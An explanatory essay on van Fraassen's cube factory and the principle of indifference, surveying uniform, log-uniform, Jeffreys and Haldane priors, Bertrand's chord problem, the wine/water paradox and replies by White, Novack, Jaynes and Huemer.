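# Van Fraassen's cube factory and the choice of parameter for ignorance priors

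## The cube factory and the argument against indifference

The cube factory is a thought experiment about the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule is most convincing in cases like the roll of a die. Someone who knows only that one of six faces will land upward has no more reason to expect a two than a five, so they give each face a probability of 1/6.

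The principle of indifference is about as old as probability theory, though John Maynard Keynes gave it that name only in 1921. Bas van Fraassen (1989), in the chapter *Indifference* of his book *Laws and Symmetry*, traces it to a 1678 memorandum in which Leibniz held that equally possible cases have equal probability. Eighteenth-century scientists applied the principle. Daniel Bernoulli, for example, observed that the orbits of the six known planets all lie within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, a twelfth of the 90 degrees possible. He treated every inclination as equally likely, raised 1/12 to the sixth power, and concluded that the probability of such an arrangement arising by accident was about three in ten million.

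Bernoulli had already gone beyond the die, because an angle can take any value in a range. A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before taking the data in question into account. For a die, it is a list of six numbers. For an angle or a length, it is a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the quantity lies in that interval. The obvious way to be indifferent about a length is to use a uniform prior, which has a flat density, so that intervals of equal length get equal probability. One can describe the size of a cube by its edge, by the area of a face or by its volume, so one must also choose which variable gets the flat density. Each choice of variable is called a parameterization, and van Fraassen's example depends on that choice.

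### Three answers to one question

A precision tool factory makes iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm, and we know nothing else about it. Van Fraassen asked how probable it is that a cube from this factory has an edge of at most 1 cm. He phrased the question in three ways and applied a uniform prior to each.

| Variable | Possible values | Values that count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
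| Area of a face | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A cube has an edge of at most 1 cm exactly when it has a face area of at most 1 cm², and exactly when it has a volume of at most 1 cm³. All three rows therefore concern the same cubes.

A change of variables shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose that the edge L is uniform on the range from 0 to 2, so that its density is 1/2 throughout. The volume V is L³, and V is at most v exactly when L is at most the cube root of v. The probability of a volume of at most v is therefore v^(1/3)/2. Differentiating gives the density of the volume:

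(1/6)v^(-2/3), for v between 0 and 8.

A uniform prior on edge length gives volume a density that grows without bound near zero and falls to 1/24 at the top of the range, whereas a uniform density on volume would be 1/8 throughout. It therefore assigns half of the probability to volumes between 0 and 1 cm³, but only about 4 per cent to volumes between 7 and 8 cm³, although the two intervals are equally wide. Conversely, a uniform prior on volume gives the edge l a density of (3/8)l², and a probability of 7/8 that the edge is longer than 1 cm. Cubing pairs edges with volumes one to one, but it does not turn equal intervals into equal intervals, so a prior cannot be uniform over both.

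Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, turn this into a general test for rules that produce priors. A rule passes if applying it directly to a new variable gives the same prior as applying it to the old variable and converting the result. The uniform rule fails even when the new variable is just the square root of the old one.

The example works with any maximum edge length, because a cube with half that edge has a quarter of the largest face area and an eighth of the largest volume. Retellings therefore use different dimensions. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson uses edges of up to one foot and asks about half a foot. *Typical Worlds* (2019) uses edges of up to 2 metres but contains an arithmetic error. It gives the volumes a range of 0 to 4 and the answer as 1/4, when the range should be 0 to 8 cubic metres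 and the answer 1/8.

The difficulty is a century older than the cube factory, and van Fraassen credits Joseph Bertrand with the first systematic account of it. The simplest of Bertrand's examples, from his *Calcul des probabilités* of 1889, has the same structure as the cubes. Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) reprints it in Sorin Bangu's translation. If a number is chosen at random between 0 and 100, the probability that it is greater than 50 is evidently 1/2. If its square is chosen at random instead, between 0 and 10,000, the probability that the square is greater than 2,500 is evidently 3/4, yet the number is greater than 50 exactly when its square is greater than 2,500. With the cubes, it is harder to blame the conflict on the phrase "at random", which leaves open how the choosing is done, because nobody has to choose anything and the question is what to expect of an object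 that a factory has already produced.

The problem also arises without a continuous quantity. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* describes an urn with white, red and blue balls. The probability of drawing white is 1/3 if the possibilities are the three colours, and 1/2 if they are white and not white. *Against Self-Location* (2024) concludes that a finite list of outcomes does not prevent the problem, since the list may be the wrong one.

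Smithson works through a case in which the answer depends heavily on the list of possibilities one treats as equally likely. An unfamiliar process yields A or B on every trial, and it has just yielded A on each of i trials. If one was indifferent beforehand between the possible proportions of As, of which there are i + 1 for i trials, the probability of another A is now (i + 1)/(i + 2). If one was indifferent between the 2^i possible sequences, it is still 1/2. After 98 As in a row, these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5, so the choice of list determines whether a long run of As is excellent evidence about the next trial or no evidence at all.

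### The argument, and the reply that the question is ill-posed

Set out in steps, the argument against the principle has four premises:

1. The questions about edge, face area and volume are logically equivalent.
2. Someone who knows only the range has no reason to favour one interval of edge over another of the same length, and the same holds for area and for volume.
3. In that state of ignorance, one should give equal intervals equal probability.
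4. Equivalent questions must get the same answer.

Together, these claims imply that 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are equal, so at least one is false. Van Fraassen rejected the rule that assigns equal probabilities in cases of ignorance, and he called the example "devastating" even by itself.

Van Fraassen himself used symmetry arguments, including the demand that equivalent questions get the same answer, and he opened the chapter with a case in which that demand succeeds. A traveller reaches a river on the morning after a storm. Bridges connect the banks and some islands, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of washing away. A boatman coming downstream needs gaps where the traveller needs bridges. On van Fraassen's map the two problems have exactly the same structure, so the traveller and the boatman have the same probability of success. But the boat gets through exactly when the traveller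 cannot cross, so that probability must be 1/2. Symmetry is enough to give the answer here because the chance that any one bridge has gone is already given. Defenders of the principle of indifference wanted to derive those initial probabilities from symmetry too. With the cubes, a rule that treats equal intervals alike gives different answers to equivalent problems, and in van Fraassen's view it thereby violates a deeper symmetry than the one it respects.

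Most writers on Bertrand's examples answer that the problems are not well posed. "How probable is an edge of at most 1 cm?" could be any of several questions, and it has no answer until someone specifies which variable is uniform. Van Fraassen agreed that the information is missing, but he objected that this reply abandons the principle of indifference while appearing to defend it, since the principle's purpose was to "fill the gap left by missing information". If we learned that a worker sets the edge by spinning an evenly balanced dial, 1/2 would be the right answer, but we would have derived it from what we know about the dial rather than from our ignorance.

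That seems right as a criticism of anyone who hopes to get a prior from ignorance alone, but it is a weaker objection to the everyday use of the principle. We could also divide the possibilities for the die into "six" and "not six" and give each a probability of 1/2. Nobody does, because we know enough about dice to choose the faces as the cases to count.

Van Fraassen was arguing against logical probability, the idea that logic alone singles out one correct probability. The best evidence that pure reasoning can deliver such numbers is Buffon's needle, an experiment in which someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. Buffon took the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line to be uniform and independent, and calculated a probability of 1/π, or about 0.318, that it crosses a line. Van Fraassen reports that experimenters have since found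 excellent agreement with this figure. But if the distance the needle's tip extends towards the line is taken to be uniform, instead of the angle, the probability is 1/4. There is a geometric reason to prefer the angle, of the kind that the physicist E. T. Jaynes built into a method for choosing priors. Even with the right variable, however, whether the calculated probabilities match the frequencies depends on how needles actually fall. Leibniz could perhaps expect them to match, since his God does nothing without a sufficient reason. Van Fraassen argued that without some such metaphysics, a good fit is luck.

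The mathematics of probability does not help to choose between the answers, because each of the three uniform priors on the cubes is mathematically valid. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) starts from the observation that measure theory, the standard foundation of the subject, contains no rigorous form of the principle of indifference and so cannot separate its valid uses from the invalid ones. The treatise looks for the missing form in inductive logic, as a generalization of a basic principle of deduction, so people are still working on the project that van Fraassen regarded as finished.

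### White's square factory

The philosopher Roger White attacks the premise about ignorance in "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence" (2010), although it looks like the safest of the four because the story stipulates it. Novack examines White's version of the example at length in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (2010). In this version, a factory makes thin square plates with a side between 0 and 2 inches, and we know nothing else about it. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side between 0 and 1 inch than one between 1 and 2 inches. We also seem to have no more reason to expect an area between 0 and 1 square inch than one between 1 and 2 square inches.

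These two judgments lead to trouble even if we assign no probabilities. A plate's side is between 0 and 1 exactly when its area is between 0 and 1. So the evidence for an area between 1 and 2 is on a par with the evidence for a side between 0 and 1, which is on a par with the evidence for a side between 1 and 2. If being on a par is transitive, an area between 1 and 2 has as much in its favour as a side between 1 and 2. But a side between 1 and 2 means an area between 1 and 4, which includes every area between 1 and 2 as well as larger ones, so we must have more reason to expect a side between 1 and 2.

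White concluded that the two judgments cannot both be true. The derivation of the contradiction does not use the principle of indifference, so the principle cannot be its source. The principle applies only where the evidence is evenly balanced, and in at least one of the two descriptions it is not.

His proof does not show which description that is, so his defence of indifference is limited. Gallow, in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, separates a weak principle of indifference, which he finds in Keynes and White, from a strong one, which he finds in Pettigrew (2016). The weak principle is that propositions with equal evidential support should get equal credence. The strong principle adds that, for someone with no evidence, all the possibilities she recognises have equal support. White's argument protects the weak principle by giving up this added claim. Without it, someone who knows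 nothing about a factory cannot derive a prior for its products, because she would first have to find out which variable has values that the evidence supports equally.

### Novack's defence

Novack also wants to keep the principle, but he thinks that White gives up too much to do so. If we deny that the evidence is evenly balanced, about the side or about the area, we imply that we have more reason to believe one possibility than another, when by hypothesis we know nothing that bears on either. Novack therefore accepts that the evidence is balanced in both cases and looks for the fault in the steps that connect the two judgments.

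On his version of the principle, if one has no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, one ought not to lean towards either. Someone can satisfy this by giving both the same degree of belief or by suspending judgment on both, so the principle doesn't require assigning numbers to beliefs.

White's argument assumes that being on a par is transitive, so that if A is on a par with B, and B with C, then A is on a par with C. Novack takes a counterexample from Branden Fitelson. You glimpse a getaway car, and the police show you a long row of colour swatches, two at a time. Neighbouring swatches look identical to you, so you never have more reason to pick one than the next. But when the police put the first beside the thousandth, you plainly have more reason to pick one than the other. Novack thinks that leaning neither way between propositions can fail to be transitive too. He concedes that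 the plates are nothing like a row of nearly identical shades, and that a critic could do without the assumption. A single principle, which he calls Heredity, is enough to restore the contradiction. It says that anyone who leans neither way between two incompatible propositions must believe the first less than anything strictly broader than the second. Suppose I lean neither way between a side of 0 to 1 and an area of 1 to 2. A side of 1 to 2 means an area of 1 to 4, which is strictly broader than an area of 1 to 2, so I must lean towards a side of 1 to 2 over a side of 0 to 1, which the principle of indifference forbids.

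The defence therefore depends on whether the case against Heredity succeeds. Suppose you suspend judgment on whether Bertrand Russell wore a red sweater on his fortieth birthday, and on whether he wore a blue one. Under Heredity, you could not then suspend judgment on whether he wore a blue top, which Novack finds absurd. In another of his cases, a stranger is thinking of two propositions that cannot both be true but could both be false, and will not tell you what they are. Surely you can remain neutral between each proposition and its negation. Novack shows that this, too, conflicts with Heredity, given some modest assumptions. Replying that one description is more natural than the other does not help here, because you have no idea what the propositions are about.

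The sweater example is persuasive if suspending judgment is distinct from having a middling degree of belief. Someone who thinks that beliefs always come in degrees will not accept it. Degrees of belief that obey the probability calculus satisfy Heredity automatically. Novack openly acknowledges that he must therefore reject the view that rational belief takes that form, much as John Norton does with a non-probabilistic account of ignorance. The principle Novack rescues rules out favouring small plates or large ones, but it does not yield a prior for the side, the area or anything else.

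Novack has another reason to want his principle to be true. If equal evidence for two rival propositions always permits us to favour either one or permits us to favour neither, then anyone who rejects the principle must accept that in some cases we may favour either one on the same evidence. Novack takes this to show what is at stake, but van Fraassen would probably have accepted it, since he ended his chapter by saying that choosing a model of the facts is a risk nobody can eliminate without giving up theorizing.

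## Choosing a prior by invariance

Ignorance might still single out a prior if we could state exactly what we are ignorant of. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, began from the requirement, which is hard to dispute, that we should assign the same prior probabilities in two problems if we have the same prior information in both. He then looked for changes that turn one problem into another about which we have the same information. A set of such changes is a transformation group. For example, if shifting the zero point of a scale doesn't change what we know, it must not change the prior either. In many cases, a condition like this leaves only one possible prior.

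### Shifts and changes of unit

Suppose two people want to know the position of an object along a line, and neither has any idea where it is. The first measures from a point b units to the left of the second's zero, so a position the second calls x is x + b to the first. Let f be the second person's density and g the first's. If they are describing the same situation, the rule for changing variables gives g(x + b) = f(x). But they are equally ignorant, so by Jaynes's requirement they must use the same function, and f(x + b) = f(x). If this holds for every b, the density is constant. The uniform prior is therefore right for someone if every shift leaves the problem the same for them.

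A change of unit multiplies instead of adding. Jaynes imagined two observers who time the same random events with watches that run at different speeds, and who both know nothing about how often the events occur. If one observer's figure for the rate is x, the other's is ax. The change-of-variables rule now gives f(x) = a·g(ax), and equal ignorance again makes f and g the same function, so

f(x) = a·f(ax) for every positive a.

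Setting x = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/x and the weight on an interval from c to d is proportional to log(d/c). This prior is called log-uniform because it is uniform in the logarithm of x. It gives the intervals from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 equal weight because their endpoints have the same ratio. Nuclear TALENT's *Assigning probabilities (I)*, a set of physics course notes, derives it the same way and calls it a Jeffreys prior, although that name more often refers to a general rule described below.

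Jaynes separated the form of a prior from its content. The form is the formula for the density, and the content is the set of probabilities that the prior gives to actual states. A uniform prior on edge length keeps its content when we convert it to volume, but its form becomes (1/6)v^(-2/3). We can convert any prior this way using the ordinary rules of probability, but no prior keeps the same form under every change of variable. Edge, area and volume conflict because the principle of indifference requires the same flat form in every variable. Jaynes required the form to stay the same only under changes that leave the problem the same.

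He also warned against using the log-uniform prior, 1/x, for a quantity merely because it is positive. If θ is uniform over all real numbers, we can describe it by a positive number α such that θ = α − 1/α. The density of α must then be proportional to 1 + 1/α², not 1/α. The log-uniform prior is justified when a change of unit leaves the problem unchanged.

### The cubes with a log-uniform prior

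Edges, areas and volumes are all positive, and changing the unit multiplies each by a constant. In *Indifference*, van Fraassen therefore tried the log-uniform prior on the cubes, after changing the range to exclude zero. With edges between 1 and 3, he asked how probable it is that an edge is at most 2. He calculated this probability using edge and area; the results for volume and for the uniform prior can be calculated in the same way.

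| Variable | Possible values | Values that count | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 to 3 | up to 2 | 0.5 | log 2/log 3 = 0.631 |
| Area of a face | 1 to 9 | up to 4 | 0.375 | log 4/log 9 = 0.631 |
| Volume | 1 to 27 | up to 8 | 0.269 | log 8/log 27 = 0.631 |

The log-uniform answers agree because log(xⁿ) = n·log x. Going from edge to area doubles both logarithms in the fraction, going from edge to volume triples both, and the factor cancels. In von Kries's puzzle about a liquid of fixed mass, one may be indifferent about either its volume or its density. Density varies as the reciprocal of volume, and the factor also cancels for a power of −1, so the log-uniform prior settles this puzzle too. Van Fraassen called the result for the cubes "a real success".

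Deriving the log-uniform prior from invariance under a change of units depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. The uniform prior on edge length is also unaffected by the choice of units. If we convert the original maximum of 2 cm to 0.79 inches, half of the probability still lies below half of the maximum. To get the log-uniform prior, we must also assume that there is a single underlying weighting of all positive lengths, that a change of unit leaves it the same, and that the known range only restricts it to an interval. Van Fraassen stated this assumption openly. Someone who thinks that the maximum is evidence about the sizes below it, as it may well be in a real factory, has no reason to accept the assumption.

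The original factory is harder to handle because its edges can be as short as we like. The weight that 1/x gives to edges between ε and 2 is log(2/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. A weighting with an infinite total is called an improper prior. It is not a probability distribution, because it cannot be scaled to total 1. Setting a smallest possible edge makes the total finite, but it replaces the answers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 with one that depends on a cutoff the problem does not specify. With a cutoff of 0.1 cm, the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is log 10/log 20, or 0.77. With a cutoff of 0.01 cm, it is log 100/log 200, or 0.87. With a cutoff of about 10⁻⁸ cm, the size of an atom, it is 0.96, and it approaches 1 as the cutoff approaches zero.

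Statisticians routinely use improper priors, but they usually have data. Berger, Bernardo and Sun show in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that an improper prior can be combined with data whenever the posterior is a proper probability distribution. That posterior is then the limit of the posteriors from a series of proper priors on ever wider ranges. They warn that when the posterior is still improper, cutting off the range doesn't solve the problem, because the conclusions depend strongly on the arbitrary cutoff. The cube factory is such a case, since we haven't seen any cubes.

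Jaynes acknowledged that the priors he derived for ignorance cannot be normalized, but replied that complete ignorance is an idealization. No practical problem, he argued, stays the same when it is moved from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula, or rescaled from the size of an atom to that of the galaxy. We always know roughly the relevant range, and the invariance argument still applies within it. This is sensible advice for a physicist who has an instrument and a rough idea of what it will measure. For the cubes, the answer then depends partly on what we know about factories.

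### Wine and water

Peter Milne raised a different objection in 1983, and van Fraassen adopted it. The objection arises even when the range excludes zero. It uses Richard von Mises's example of a glass containing 10 cc of wine and water mixed, with at least 1 cc of each. How probable is it that at least half of the mixture is water?

Let b be the proportion of water in the mixture, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With a log-uniform prior on b, the probability that b is at least 0.5 is

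(log 0.9 − log 0.5)/(log 0.9 − log 0.1) = 0.267.

Now let x be the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9. At least half of the mixture is water exactly when x is at most 1. With a log-uniform prior on x, the probability is

(log 1 − log(1/9))/(log 9 − log(1/9)) = 0.5.

As with the cubes, the two descriptions are equivalent and the prior has the same form in both, but this time the answers differ because of the formula connecting the variables, x = (1 − b)/b. If x were a constant times a power of b, then log x would be a constant plus a multiple of log b, and equal ratios of b would correspond to equal ratios of x. The subtraction in 1 − b prevents this. When b triples from 0.1 to 0.3, x falls by a factor of about 3.9, but when b triples again to 0.9, x falls by a factor of 21. A log-uniform prior on b therefore gives the two intervals equal probability, while a log-uniform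 prior on x does not. Uniform priors on b and x would also give different answers, because a uniform prior stays uniform when the variable is multiplied by a constant or has a constant added to it, but not when the formula involves division by b.

Because b and x are pure numbers, changing cubic centimetres to pints alters neither, so invariance under changes of unit gives no reason to make either one log-uniform. But the same problem arises with the volumes, which do have units. A log-uniform prior on the volume of water, from 1 to 9 cc, again gives 0.267, while the same prior on the volume of wine gives 0.733, and a change of unit affects both volumes in the same way. The symmetry between wine and water is some reason to prefer a log-uniform prior on the ratio x, which treats them alike and gives 0.5. However, this symmetry is an additional assumption, and it doesn't determine a complete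 prior. A uniform prior on b also treats wine and water alike, but it gives a different probability that, say, at least 7 cc is water.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, named wine and water as a problem to which he did not see how to apply his method unambiguously. He suggested that the problem may leave so much unspecified that no solution can be invariant under all the changes it allows. This would reverse the usual diagnosis, which is that too little is specified to fix an answer.

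### Random chords

That paper is mainly about a problem where Jaynes thought that the method did succeed, the most famous of Bertrand's examples. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a chord of the circle at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? A chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Again there are three answers:

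- If the distance of the midpoint from the centre is uniform, the probability is 1/2.
- If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is uniform around the circumference, the probability is 1/3, because the other end must fall on the middle third.
- If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand's question does not specify which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these.

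Jaynes looked for the density of the chord's midpoint. Since the observer's direction makes no difference, this density can depend only on the distance r from the centre. He then considered a smaller circle with the same centre. Every straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger one, and the two problems must have the same solution apart from scale. The density per unit area must then be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q, which makes the probability of a long chord (1/2)^q. This allows the answers 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2), but rules out the method that gives 1/3, because its density is not a power of r.

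Requiring that the answer not depend on the circle's position rules out one of the two remaining answers. Suppose a straw crosses two circles of equal size, one slightly displaced from the other. It makes a chord in each, and the two chords have different midpoints. As the straw's position varies, the midpoints in one circle fill a region, and the corresponding midpoints in the other fill another. These regions must have equal probability, since the same straws produce both. Jaynes showed that this holds for all regions only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely followed the predicted distribution.

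Jaynes did not think this agreement was luck. Any other distribution of straws would give different results on different circles, and a person who cannot be sure of hitting the circle surely lacks the skill to produce such a distribution. He concluded that the principle of indifference is dangerous when applied to events, because we have to guess which ones are equally possible, but legitimate when applied to whole problems, because a problem's wording determines which details are left unspecified.

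Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the wording of Bertrand's chord problem does not determine its answer. He derived all three of Bertrand's answers from invariance under the same changes of direction, size and position. These invariances lead to different answers depending on how the chord is produced.

In one of his procedures, a straw is pinned to a dart. The dart lands somewhere in the circle, and the experimenter turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we displace the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. In Jaynes's experiment, the line stayed fixed and the midpoint changed. Invariance under displacement therefore requires a given patch of floor to have the same probability whichever circle we consider. The density must be constant, so q = 2 and the probability is 1/4.

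To get 1/3, the experimenter stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle and walks in the direction it points to the circumference. A second spin there gives the direction of the chord. Two angles describe the result, and they do not depend on the circle's size, or on its position if that is fixed before the first spin. The only remaining choice is the direction from which to measure each angle, and if this makes no difference, both angles must be uniformly distributed. Drory tested a related procedure by standing a pointed stick on the circumference and letting it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords, or 33.9 per cent, were longer than the side of the triangle.

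The falling stick picks out a whole chord directly, just as a tossed straw does, so I don't think tossing straws can be singled out as the natural way to pick a chord. Jaynes proved a result about lines that fall without regard to where the circle is, and tossing straws confirmed it, but Bertrand did not specify that the lines fall this way. Drory concluded that Jaynes's method is useful for calculating a distribution once we know the procedure, especially when it is unclear which variable the procedure makes uniform, but the method can't be used to work out which procedure to assume.

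Jaynes claimed less for the method than some of his readers have. In the earlier paper, he wrote that complete ignorance is too vague to yield a prior unless one also specifies the transformations. He added that there might be other ways to define ignorance and that his might not work for every problem. In the later paper, he assumed that a problem has a definite solution as a courtesy to whoever poses it, an assumption to be dropped if someone proves otherwise. Van Fraassen seized on this because it turns a claim about what pure thought can establish into advice about how to begin.

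### The Jeffreys prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys had earlier found a rule that doesn't require us to choose a transformation group. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) describes how he began with separate rules for different ranges. He gave a constant density to a quantity confined to a bounded interval or free to take any value, and a density of 1/x to one that can be any positive number. These rules don't help with the original cubes, because their edges, areas and volumes all lie in bounded intervals. Each therefore gets a constant density, which leads to van Fraassen's three answers again.

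In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a general rule based on the statistical model, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of the unknown quantity θ. The rule uses the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. I(θ) is the expected value of minus the second derivative, with respect to θ, of the log probability of the data. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ). Switching to another variable φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)², and so multiplies its square root by |dθ/dφ|. A density changes by the same factor when we convert it from θ to φ. The rule therefore passes Rathmanner and Hutter's test of consistency between variables, which the uniform rule fails.

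The cube factory has no model of the data, because it has no data. We could add some by supposing that an inspector is about to measure a cube:

- If a ruler measures the edge with an error whose typical size is the same for all cubes, the information about the edge is constant and the Jeffreys prior is uniform on edge length.
- If the inspector measures volume by displacing water, again with an error of constant size, the prior is uniform on volume.
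- If the error is a constant percentage of the true value, the prior is log-uniform.

Each of these priors gives consistent answers about edge, area and volume. But two inspectors who know equally little about the factory would have different priors because they own different instruments, which is odd if a prior is meant to describe what they know about the cubes.

Jeffreys came to see the choice of prior as a convention, like the choice of units of measurement, which scientists can settle by international agreement. Kass and Wasserman point out that he therefore did not need ignorance to have a unique representation. Convention is a reasonable basis for statistical practice, and Berger (2025) describes the Jeffreys prior as the most commonly used prior in objective Bayesian analysis, the branch of statistics that looks for standard priors. But this does not rebut van Fraassen's argument,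 because logic does not dictate a convention. Jeffreys also did not always follow his own rule. For a bell-shaped distribution with unknown mean and spread σ, the rule gives 1/σ², which he rejected in favour of 1/σ.

Even a simple problem with a clear model has several candidate priors. Suppose that a process succeeds with an unknown chance θ on each trial. Bayes and Laplace used the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, and the Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, puts still more there and is improper. After s successes in n trials, they give these probabilities of success on the next trial:

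| Prior | Density proportional to | Probability of success | After 5 in 30 | After 1 in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | (s + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.188 | 0.667 |
| Jeffreys | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | (s + ½)/(n + 1) | 0.177 | 0.75 |
| Haldane | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | s/n | 0.167 | undefined |

Berger and colleagues compare the uniform and Jeffreys priors using an example with 5 successes in 30 trials. They consider the difference negligible in practice because the remaining uncertainty about θ is about 0.07.

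Jaynes derived the Haldane prior from a transformation group. He imagined a population whose members hold every sort of opinion about θ and all receive the same evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies each person's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by the same factor. Jaynes called the population completely ignorant if the distribution of opinions is the same afterwards as before. The odds must then be log-uniform, which gives the Haldane prior on θ. The log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water is the same prior, restricted to proportions of wine between 0.1 and 0.9.

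The choice matters most when there is little data. If one sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water, we are confident that the next will too, but the uniform prior gives this a probability of only 2/3. The Haldane prior fits our intuition better, because after one success the posterior is concentrated overwhelmingly at θ = 1, although it is still improper and gives no definite probability. Jaynes explained that the two priors describe different states of knowledge. The Haldane prior applies when we do not even know that both outcomes are possible. Updating it on one success and one failure gives the uniform prior.

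## Privileging a parameter, averaging, or giving up a single prior

The cube factory has too few symmetries for an invariance argument to determine the answer. Another way to defend the principle of indifference is to justify applying it to one variable and not the others. The usual suggestion is that some quantities are physically more basic and should get the uniform prior.

### Physically basic quantities

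Jeffrey Mikkelson applied this idea to wine and water in *Dissolving the Wine/Water Paradox* (2004). He argued that we should be indifferent about the amounts of wine and water, because their ratio depends on how much of each is in the glass. In the 10 cc glass with at least 1 cc of each liquid, a uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water, from 1/9 to 9, gives a probability of 0.1 that at least half of the mixture is water. A uniform prior on the ratio of water to wine over the same range gives 0.9. A uniform prior on the volume of either liquid gives 0.5. The two volume priors agree because each volume is 10 cc minus the other, and subtracting from a constant doesn't change the length of an interval.

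However, whether the amounts are basic depends on how someone filled the glass. Suppose a waiter added an unknown quantity of water to a litre of wine and then poured 10 cc of the mixture. The unknown quantity is now a ratio, the amount of water per litre of wine, and a uniform prior on it gives 0.9. In *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, Burock (2005) offered several alternatives to Mikkelson's solution and concluded that considering a probability apart from the set of possible outcomes to which the event belongs is meaningless.

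Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposed the Explanatory Priority Proviso, a general rule for assigning equal probabilities at the most explanatorily basic level. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier states than later ones, and parts than wholes. Suppose someone drew a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then turned a lamp on if the marble was red and off otherwise. Indifference about the lamp gives red a probability of 1/2, while indifference about the marble gives 1/3. The second answer is clearly better, and the proviso explains why, since the draw determined whether the lamp was on.

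Huemer's continuous example is closer to the cubes. Sue drove 100 miles in between one and two hours, and we want the probability that the trip took at most an hour and a half. A uniform prior on the duration gives 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 mph, and a trip of at most an hour and a half requires at least 66.7 mph, so a uniform prior on speed gives 2/3. Huemer chose 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, the speed causes the duration. It doesn't matter to him that we define speed in terms of distance and time, since he is concerned with what explains what in the world.

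But Sue may have picked her speed to arrive in time for an appointment, in which case the duration explains the speed. We can also trace the causes further back, to engine power. At high speeds, the power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of the speed. If we treat power as proportional to that cube and give it a uniform prior, the answer is 0.80. Huemer acknowledged that we often do not know the most basic level. He recommended using the most basic one we know of, and correcting our probabilities if we discover a deeper one.

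Smithson remarks that it is not obvious how the proviso applies to van Fraassen's cubes. If the factory saws them from iron bars, the setting of the saw determines the edge length, the edge length explains the volume, and the answer is 1/2. If workers pour a measured volume of molten iron into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the edge length, and the answer is 1/8. With a rigid mould, the edge length again explains the volume, unless the toolmaker chose the mould's dimensions to produce cubes of a certain weight.

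Anyone who knows which of these happens has information that van Fraassen's story leaves out. They still know less than they would about a worker who sets the edge by spinning a balanced dial, because they know which quantity the factory controls but not which values it favours. They can still apply the principle of indifference to that quantity, so the reply does not abandon the principle, but it helps only people who already know something about the process. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, thought it far-fetched that one description should have a property that entitles it alone to equal probabilities. Even if one did, he asked, wouldn't the paradoxes return for someone too ignorant to know about that property?

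Huemer was mainly interested in induction, where the proviso depends on a metaphysical theory. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar process that yields A or B, a run of As is evidence for another A if we start out indifferent between proportions, but not if we start out indifferent between sequences. Huemer argued that the process has an objective chance of yielding A, which explains the outcomes. A uniform prior on that chance gives the same predictions as indifference between proportions. If laws of nature are only summaries of what happens, as David Lewis held, the individual outcomes are more basic than the chance, so we should be indifferent between sequences and cannot learn from a run of As. Huemer took this as a reason to reject views like Lewis's. Smithson objects that Huemer has not ruled out a chance that changes over time, including one that falls to zero just after the last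 trial we observed.

In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz suggests giving equal prior probability to propositions that are equally simple and equally specific. He proposes this partly because indifference between all detailed possibilities, such as the sequences of As and Bs, makes it impossible to learn. Favouring simple hypotheses avoids this problem, but we can measure simplicity only relative to a language, and Schwarz does not know how to define the right one. He admits that it is "completely unclear" what his principle implies for the cube factory.

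### Averaging over the possibilities

Huemer had a suggestion for cases where people disagree about which level is basic: move to a more abstract level and be indifferent between the competing theories. If the factory might control either edges or volumes, this gives (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 5/16. If it might also control face areas, the average is

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8)/3 = 7/24, or about 0.29.

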